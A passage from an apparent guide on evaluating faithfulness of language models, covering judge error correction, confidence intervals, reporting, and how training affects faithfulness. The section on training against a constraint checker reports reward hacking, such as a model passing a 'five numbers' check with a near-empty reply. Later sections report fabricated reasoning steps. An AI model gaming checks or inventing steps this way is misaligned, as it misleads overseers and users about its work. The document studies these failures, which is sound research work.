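Let t be the true-pass rate, the share of faithful responses that the judge passes, and f the false-pass rate, the share of unfaithful responses that it passes. Let θ be the tested model's true rate of faithful responses and R the rate that the judge reports. The earlier formula for detectors then becomes

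R = t × θ + f × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (R − f) / (t − f).

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, t is 210/252 = 0.833 and f is 35/68 = 0.515. For GPT-5, they are 0.726 and 0.324. If each judge reported that a model was faithful 70 percent of the time, the corrected rates would be

Gemini 2.5 Flash: (0.700 − 0.515) / (0.833 − 0.515) = 58 percent

GPT-5: (0.700 − 0.324) / (0.726 − 0.324) = 93 percent.

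The same reported score could therefore describe a mediocre model or an excellent one, depending on the judge. GPT-5 would give a perfectly faithful model only about 73 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would give about 51 percent to a model that fabricated something in every response.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges and add a confidence interval. Apart from small adjustments, the interval is θ ± 1.96 × √V, where

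V = [R(1 − R)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)².

Here n is the number of test responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled unfaithful and faithful responses. With all 1,719 FACTS requests and a reported score of 70 percent, the full formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 39 to 77 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80 to 100 percent for GPT-5. FACTS publishes margins of about 2 points for most models, which match the margins that the number of requests alone would give.

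### Why the correction is fragile

Most of the uncertainty in the Gemini interval comes from having only 68 unfaithful examples. An unlimited supply of test requests would narrow the interval from 38 points to about 35. Labelling more unfaithful responses would help more, but a model that rarely fabricates produces few of them. A weaker model could supply extra examples, but its fabrications may be easier for the judge to detect.

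Dividing by t − f enlarges all the other errors. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. It is 0.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so each point of error in the reported score becomes about three points after the correction.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the labelled responses as on the responses of the model being tested. The FACTS results suggest otherwise. The benchmark averages its two judges' scores, and on average the judges pass 78.0 percent of faithful responses and 41.9 percent of unfaithful ones. Correcting for these rates raises Gemini 2.5 Pro's published score from 74.2 percent to a plausible 90 percent, but turns o3's 36.2 percent into an impossible −16 percent. The eligibility check, which fails evasive responses, may explain a little of this. More likely, the judges are harsher on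 o3's responses than on the labelled ones, or 68 examples were too few to estimate the false-pass rate well.

Differences in the judge's error rates matter most when comparing models. Suppose two models are both faithful 80 percent of the time, and the judge passes 83 percent of the faithful responses from each. It passes 50 percent of model P's unfaithful responses but only 40 percent of model Q's, perhaps because Q's fabrications are more obvious. The judge's overall pass rates are then 76.4 percent for P and 74.4 percent for Q. Correcting both with the judge's error rates for P widens this false gap from 2 points to 6.

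Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with real data. Two judges graded answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
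| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The raw verdicts favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction made the error much larger while still looking precise. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends checking J for each model before correcting anything, but this check can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal and J did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

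These questions had known answers and were not closed-domain tasks, and the judges were unusually poor at the biology ones. But uneven error rates are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company or family, and advises checking each judge against correct answers for every model it scores. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts the judge's output to reduce such biases for many groups of responses at once. This has worked for verdicts on which of two answers people prefer, a different task from finding fabrications.

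### Using human labels and verdicts together

Many statisticians now prefer a method called prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the tested model's own responses, and the evaluator measures how far the judge is off on that sample:

estimate = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample).

Suppose a judge passes 70 percent of 2,000 summaries. People label a random sample of 200 and pass 79 percent, while the judge passes 71 percent of the same 200. The estimate is 70 + (79 − 71) = 78 percent. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight if they are unreliable. This method doesn't divide by J, so a weak judge can't inflate the errors in the same way.

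In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbot responses, using human labels for a tenth of each dataset. The 90 percent confidence intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide. Those from the Rogan–Gladen correction were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful. Intervals from the raw verdicts were worse still, because for some pairs they never contained the true value.

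However, each dataset had only 41 to 49 labels, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give intervals about 24 to 26 points wide. These judges therefore saved no human work. A judge's verdicts help only if they correlate well with human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that the square of this correlation should be at least 0.4, at which point adding the verdicts is like having about one and a half times as many human labels. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use if the squared correlation is below 0.2.

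On the FACTS counts above, the squared correlation is 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.12 for GPT-5. At those levels, 100 human labels plus any number of verdicts from either judge would be worth only about 110 to 113 human labels. The 320 responses may have been harder to judge than usual, but the result is still poor for the judges of a leading benchmark.

Fiedler also tried PPI++ on the biology questions, with separate labels for each model. It correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, when the true lead was 4.8. The method also needs new labels for every model, which is expensive for a leaderboard. Lee and colleagues object that it becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different share of faithful responses from the test set, as happens when a team reuses old labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, provided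 the judge's error rates stay the same. A team testing its own product can avoid the problem by labelling a fresh random sample.

### Smaller traps in confidence intervals

Significance tests on a judge's raw verdicts can produce false findings even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of judges that rated responses on a scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small consistent bias looks significant when a judge has little random noise. With yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

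A rate estimated from a small sample is uncertain even when people supply all the labels. If 50 responses contain no fabrications, the simplest formula gives a fabrication rate of zero with no margin of error. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for a single yes-or-no rate, runs from 0 to about 7 percent for the same sample. Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

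Another common method is to resample the data many times and see how much the result varies. Fiedler uses it throughout, but Arawjo found most versions overconfident with fewer than 100 items. For claim-level scores, the evaluator should resample whole responses, because claims from the same response aren't independent. An ordinary interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, as *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out, so a team shouldn't keep adding labels until the result looks good.

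More elaborate statistical models can help with large benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency, applied one kind to 22 language models' results on three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. For most teams, though, reporting any interval would be progress. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16 percent reported any statistics.

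### What to report

Here is how the library might report a test of its summarising model, with made-up figures:

| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 96% | 480 of 500 requests |
| Wholly faithful responses | 88% (83 to 92%) | People labelled a random 200 |
| Faithful claims | 97% | About 5 claims per response |
| Coverage of essential facts | 91% | Fact lists written in advance |
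| All explicit constraints met | 94% | Programs and a model judge |
| Appropriate for members | 98% | Three raters and a written policy |

If a model judge had supplied the faithfulness labels, the report would also need to give the judge's name, version and prompt, its two pass rates for each model tested, and the number of human labels used to estimate those rates. It should also state whether the score is raw or corrected, and whether the interval accounts for the judge's errors or only for the choice of requests. If the judge turns out to be poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.

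A report should show the three judgements separately because the same total can come from different faults. The FACTS image benchmark counts a response as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. On that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.9 percent and GPT-5 scored 44.1 percent, a difference within the margin of error. But Gemini covered the essential facts more often (67.7 percent to 59.9 percent), while GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7 percent to 58.8 percent). A developer would need to fix different faults in each model, and a customer who cared mainly about wrong statements would have a reason to prefer GPT-5.

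*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, likewise advises measuring the parts of a concept separately, or at least without confusing them.

Sometimes a manager needs one number to decide whether to release a model. The most meaningful one is the share of all requests that received a response acceptable on all three judgements. This share can't be calculated from the three separate rates, so the evaluator has to work it out response by response. The evaluator should also choose the scoring rule before seeing any results. An average of the three rates is harder to defend, because a high score for appropriateness can offset fabricated details.

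## When improving one measure worsens another

Retraining a model to improve one score often changes the others. In OpenAI's 2022 evaluation, the supervised model fabricated least, but people preferred InstructGPT's responses. To interpret a change in one score, a developer has to compare the model before and after training, using the same requests and the same judge, and check the other measures.

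Suppose the library retrains its summarising model, and the share of wholly faithful responses rises from 88 to 92 percent. Shorter responses could explain the rise. If 97.4 percent of claims were faithful both before and after, and errors are independent, cutting the average response from five claims to three would be enough. The score could also rise if the model declined the difficult requests or copied more sentences from the notice. The developer should therefore check response length, coverage and answer rate before concluding that the training worked.

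### Instruction training and faithfulness

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models to see whether learning to follow instructions conflicts with staying faithful to a source text. The source-bound training data consisted of news summaries and questions with supporting passages. The instruction data had about 257,000 examples from public collections such as Dolly-15K and ShareGPT, and they removed any that came with a source text.

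GPT-4 rated how well the models followed open-ended instructions. The simple version of SummaC, an entailment-based detector, scored the faithfulness of summaries and sentence-length answers. A program checked whether short answers appeared word for word in the passages.

In one experiment, researchers trained LLaMA-7B first on data whose answers must come from a supplied source, then on instruction data. The second stage raised its instruction score from 0.30 to 0.74 but lowered its faithfulness on summaries and sentence-length answers from 0.82 to 0.55. The overlap between its responses and the reference answers barely changed (0.34 to 0.32), so a team tracking only that overlap would have missed the drop in faithfulness.

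For the opposite experiment, they took Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA that other researchers had trained on conversations, and trained it on the source-bound tasks. The table also includes their two remedies, mixing the data and a method called RESET.

| Further training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, summaries and sentences | Faithfulness, short answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
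| Source-bound tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Both kinds of data mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed data, then RESET | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixed data, then RESET with fewer examples | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Training on source-bound tasks alone lowered the instruction score by 38 percent. The rise from 0.10 to 0.92 on short answers overstates the improvement, because a correct answer written as a full sentence scores zero unless that exact sentence appears in the passage.

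Response length accounts for some of the losses, since training on the instruction data made responses longer and training on the source-bound data made them shorter. LLaMA's faithfulness fell for both short and long responses, but more for long ones. In a sample of Vicuna's responses, the instruction score fell by 36.8 percent overall and by 22.0 percent among responses whose length hardly changed.

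Mixing the data reduced the drop in instruction following from 0.30 to 0.04 and kept nearly all the gain in faithfulness. Wu and colleagues call this result far from ideal, but it suggests that the models lost skills mainly because the second stage of training didn't cover them, not because the two skills are incompatible.

RESET starts from the model trained on mixed data and has four steps:

1. The model writes several responses to each training request, with different amounts of randomness in its choice of words.
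2. Automatic judges score each response. The total is the task score plus twice the instruction score or twice the faithfulness score, depending on the kind of request.
3. The method keeps the best response to each request.
4. The developer trains the model briefly on 8,000 of these responses.

A second version, which sampled more responses and kept only 2,000 examples, had the highest faithfulness score on summaries and sentences. However, Wu and colleagues used the same measures to select the training responses and to calculate the final scores. Entailment-based detectors tend to favour wording copied from the source, so some of the rise from 0.80 to 0.92 may reflect more copying. They also tested RESET on unfamiliar datasets, but with the same measures, and no people rated the responses.

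### Does the trade-off persist in later models?

Later research has found the same kind of loss in other models. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, observed that a model's reliance on supplied text first rises during instruction training and then falls. They found this pattern with three instruction datasets and in the Llama, Mistral and Pythia families. They attribute the fall to training examples in which the text repeats something the model already knows. For instance, if a passage states that Paris is the capital of France, a model can correctly answer a question about France's capital without using the passage, so the example does little to teach it to use supplied text.

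*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss. Instructions that depend on a supplied text were rare in all three datasets examined. Marking those examples with a special indicator during training reduced the loss in three models without harming their general ability to follow instructions. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes a model trained more directly, on instructions that required strict adherence to a supplied set of claims. The model stayed well grounded in the text, and training on preferences between responses improved it further.

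There is less evidence on the effect of model size. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on law, health, economics and psychology. At every size, training with more supporting text improved accuracy when the test supplied supporting text. It generally lowered accuracy when the test supplied no text or text that contradicted the correct answer. The largest of these models is twice the size of LLaMA-7B but small by current standards, so how far the trade-off affects the leading commercial models is uncertain.

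The loss on contradictory text also depends on the task. If the user asks for an answer only from the document, a model that gives the document's wrong answer has done as asked. The same training can therefore make a model better at closed-domain tasks and worse at open-domain ones. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that encouraging models to rely on supplied text can help, but does harm when they should rely on their own knowledge.

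Training can also shift the balance between answering and declining. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tested 39 models by asking each question twice, once with a text that supported an answer and once with a text that didn't. Most errors came from answering without enough information. Training a model to decline more often can fix this, but the model may learn a shortcut if the answerable and unanswerable examples come from different sources. For example, if all the unanswerable training questions were about news articles, it might learn to decline questions about news. Pairing each question with both kinds of text in training and testing avoids this.

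### Training on faithful and stubborn answers

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Context-DPO* large gains in faithfulness with almost no loss of general knowledge. They altered facts in passages about well-known subjects and wrote two answers to each question, a faithful one based on the altered passage and a "stubborn" one based on the real world. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore is an American citizen and Željko Komšić is the leader of the United States. If the question is who is head of state of Moore's country, the faithful answer is Komšić and the stubborn one is Charles III.

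They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For a faithful answer f and a stubborn answer s, the quantity that training minimises is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(f)/π₀(f)) − log(π(s)/π₀(s))]).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before training, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls as training makes the faithful answer more likely relative to the stubborn one.

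The headline gains range from 35 percent for Llama 2 7B to 280 percent for Qwen2-7B, but these are averages of relative increases. In the hardest of the three tests, Qwen2-7B's share of faithful answers rose from 10.0 to 54.9 percent, a relative gain of 449 percent that pulls its average up. Averaged across the three tests, its share rose from about 19 to 63 percent and Llama 2's from 49 to 66 percent, which are still large improvements. Ordinary training on the faithful answers alone had almost no effect, raising Qwen2-7B from 24.0 to 24.8 percent on the simplest test, so the rejected answers seem to matter a great deal.

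Bi and colleagues checked for harmful side effects by testing the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, without supplying any text. The share of questions on which the models ranked the correct option first changed by between −2.0 and +0.6 percentage points.

This doesn't contradict *Dancing in Chains*, because the two studies looked for different side effects. Bi and colleagues didn't measure the quality of open-ended responses, where Vicuna lost most. Their instruction-following test asked models to accept edited facts, so it was another test of following supplied text. They also used only contradictory passages, and a model that learns to repeat altered facts could still add a storm to the library's notice or answer a question when the text contains no answer.

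### Why instruction-tuned models may follow a text less

Developers usually release a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and an instruct version trained to follow requests. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, found that the instruct version usually follows a false statement supplied by the user less than the base model does, although it might be expected to pay more attention to what the user supplies.

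They wrote 3,462 false statements in 19 ways each, such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London". After each one, they asked the model whether London was the capital and whether Paris was. A model counted as following the statement only if it answered yes to the first question and no to the second. They left out facts that the model didn't already know. The main results cover 16 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

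There were exceptions. The instruct version of Qwen3-8B followed the false statements 18.1 percentage points more often than its base version. The base version of Llama 3 1B was more easily swayed than the instruct version when the statements varied in certainty, but less easily swayed when they cited a source. Larger Llama and Gemma models tended to follow false statements less, but Qwen3's instruct models followed them often at every size.

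*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found the same fall from base to instruct models in three model families, but only for brief contradictions with no supporting evidence. It treats this as an improvement, because a model that knows the capital of France should reject an unsupported claim that the capital is London.

That is a fair interpretation for ordinary conversation. Du and colleagues didn't tell the models to answer only from the statement, so these weren't closed-domain tasks, and Jeripity Venkata's results show how much that instruction matters. If a model relies less on supplied text after retraining, its developer should therefore repeat the test with that instruction. If the model still departs from the text, its closed-domain performance has probably worsened. If it doesn't, it may simply have become better at distinguishing closed-domain requests from other requests.

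Comparing base and instruct versions doesn't show which part of the training caused a change, because developers usually combine several methods and datasets. Goyal and colleagues' measurements during instruction training are better evidence on that point.

### Training against the check itself

A developer can use a constraint checker as a training signal. The model writes a response, a program checks whether it meets the constraints, and reinforcement learning makes passing responses more likely. This risks reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

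*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, published in October 2026, gives an example from IFBench, the test of unfamiliar constraints. When DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request that had no constraint, three model judges gave the response an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program passed this response, but the judges gave it 2.00.

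Among the leading models in the study, those that satisfied more constraints tended to write lower-quality responses. This is only a correlation between models that differ in many ways, so the researchers also compared three OLMo 3 models, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training, before and after reinforcement learning. All three satisfied more constraints afterwards but wrote worse responses. This isn't conclusive either, because OLMo's reinforcement learning included other tasks.

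The best evidence comes from their own training runs. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, in five configurations, on about 95,000 requests with constraints. They did this once with only the program's verdict as the reward and once with a correction called CALIF, keeping the other training settings the same. The averages on IFBench were:

| Training | Requests with all constraints met | Quality, out of 10 |
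|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Program's verdict only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Response quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on requests that the original model had failed and the newly trained model passed. It fell by 1.26 points even on requests that both versions passed. The smallest model's average response shrank from 485 to 152 tokens, which suggests that it had learned to leave out content that might break a constraint.

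#### What the reward leaves out

The researchers explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. Then

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x).

The first factor on the right is the probability that the response satisfies the constraints, and the second is how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone. The program checks only the first. For the response "No. 0 1 2 3 4", the first factor is very high and the second is very low.

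Simply adding a reward for the second factor doesn't work. In a test on the smallest model, responses grew to an average of 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Quality fell to 1.91, even lower than with the program's verdict alone.

CALIF instead sets a range for each request. Before training, the original model writes one response with the constraints and one without. The method calculates how likely each would be as an answer to the request alone, and these two values normally become the lower and upper limits. During training, the reward depends on where a new response falls:

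| Likelihood of the new response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the range | The program's score |
| Within the range | The program's score, plus a small bonus if it meets any constraint |
| Above the range | Zero |

The lower limit discourages responses that ignore the request, and the upper limit discourages repetition. Without the lower limit, quality in the smallest model fell to 2.16, compared with 4.01 for the full method.

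CALIF kept quality steady but achieved less than half of the improvement in following constraints. Some of the lost improvement was probably not worth keeping, since it came from responses like DeepSeek's. A common alternative is to penalise the model more heavily for moving away from its original behaviour. In the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to restore the original quality reduced the improvement in following constraints to less than one percentage point.

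Another option is to use a larger model to judge quality during training. For Tülu 3 8B, this gave slightly better quality than CALIF (5.43 compared with 5.23), but the trained model met fewer constraints, and the method required running a second model. The evaluators measured quality with the same prompt as the judge, which probably favoured this method.

None of these scores measures fabrication, so the developer of a closed-domain product would have to check separately whether the retrained model had started inventing details to satisfy constraints. At least one of those checks should not be used in training.

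### The effect of extended reasoning

Several reasoning models did badly on Vectara's leaderboard, but they differ from the other models there in many ways besides reasoning. A better comparison uses one model and varies only how much it reasons before answering.

In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) raised GPT-5's reasoning setting from minimal to high. As they did, two automatic measures of faithfulness, SummaC and AlignScore, fell on instructional articles, scientific papers and tables. Overlap with the reference summaries stayed about the same, so the extra reasoning brought no visible benefit.

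Additional reasoning makes GPT-5 slightly less faithful, but a comparison between models would have suggested that reasoning helps. At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-5 had the best average faithfulness in the study, ahead of the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 with any of the prompting methods tested. People also rated GPT-5's summaries the most faithful of the five systems they judged. GPT-5's advantage may come from other parts of its training.

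A second test, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, had no clear result:

| Reasoning budget in tokens | News: SummaC | News: AlignScore | Papers: SummaC | Papers: AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.322 | 0.492 | 0.483 | 0.878 |
| 256 | 0.328 | 0.616 | 0.476 | 0.976 |
| 1,024 | 0.318 | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.747 |

For scientific papers, the largest budget scored best on SummaC and worst on AlignScore. Yuan and Zhang used 100 documents from each dataset and ran each setting once, so some of these differences may be noise. The GPT-5 result depends on the same two measures, so their disagreement is also a reason for caution about that result.

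Reasoning has little effect on the hallucination rates of more recent models in *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against artificial worlds whose facts are known in advance. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8 percent of cases without reasoning and in 4.8 to 5.0 percent with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2 percent to between 7.7 and 8.1 percent. Most of Claude's increase came from questions about causes, where its rate rose from 19.7 percent to between 24.0 and 27.1 percent. Those questions require inference, which gives the model more opportunity to go beyond the evidence.

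Reasoning can help a lot when the hard part of a task is finding information. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) gave two models long lists of records and asked them for the record at a certain position or the number of records in a category.

| Task | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a record by position | Qwen | 13.0% | 97.7% |
| Find a record by position | Gemma | 26.3% | 78.0% |
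| Count a category | Qwen | 32.3% | 96.0% |
| Count a category | Gemma | 30.3% | 61.7% |

The two modes also had different instructions and length limits, but these are unlikely to explain such large gains. Evaluators can therefore expect reasoning to help with extraction and counting in long documents, but shouldn't assume it will make summaries more faithful. Reasoning can also do harm when a document contradicts what a model learned in training, as when Claude Sonnet's reasoning led it to treat official documents as parodies.

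Training a model to reason differs from letting it reason for longer. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, with the same data and rewards, but required only one copy to reason before acting. The rate of hallucinated tool use rose sharply in that copy and only moderately in the other. This is good evidence that training the model to reason caused the larger increase, but calling the wrong tool is a different fault from misreporting a source text.

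### Reasoning steps that leave the source

A model can reach a correct answer through a fabricated step. Suppose a library member asks whether a book due on 10 March can be returned on 12 April. A model might reason that the library reopens on 1 April, that 10 March therefore falls during the closure, and that the new due date is 15 April. It correctly answers yes, and the notice supports that answer, but the model invented the reopening date. An evaluator who checked only the answer would miss the fabrication.

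In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label each step of 437 reasoning traces from ten models. The questions required combining facts from Wikipedia passages or drawing logical conclusions from exam texts. A step counted as faithful if the supplied text supported or logically implied it. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5 percent still reached the correct answer.

The labels are fairly reliable, with a kappa of 0.82, but they don't measure the usual error rate because the researchers selected traces on which model judges disagreed, much as FaithBench did with summaries. In this difficult sample, 29 to 49 percent of steps were unfaithful, depending on the dataset.

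They also tested training that rewards only the final answer. The table gives answer scores on the Wikipedia questions and the average faithfulness of reasoning steps, as judged by Qwen3.5-27B.

| Model and reward | Answer score | Faithfulness of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, before training | 17.7 | 67.7 |
| Reward for answers only | 39.1 | 63.6 |
| Reward for answers and steps | 40.1 | 74.6 |
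| Qwen3 8B, before training | 53.2 | 78.3 |
| Reward for answers only | 60.2 | 76.1 |
| Reward for answers and steps | 63.5 | 79.1 |

Rewarding only the answers made two of the three models more accurate but their reasoning less faithful. The 4-billion-parameter model's faithfulness rose slightly, from 77.3 to 77.7. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both accuracy and faithfulness at all three sizes.

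A second judge, from the Gemma family, gave similar results. But Qwen3.5-27B had also helped label the data used to train the step reward, as had another Gemma model, so some of the gain in faithfulness could reflect these judges' preferences. The answer scores also rose when the reward covered the steps, and they are more independent evidence because Pham and colleagues calculated them against known answers.
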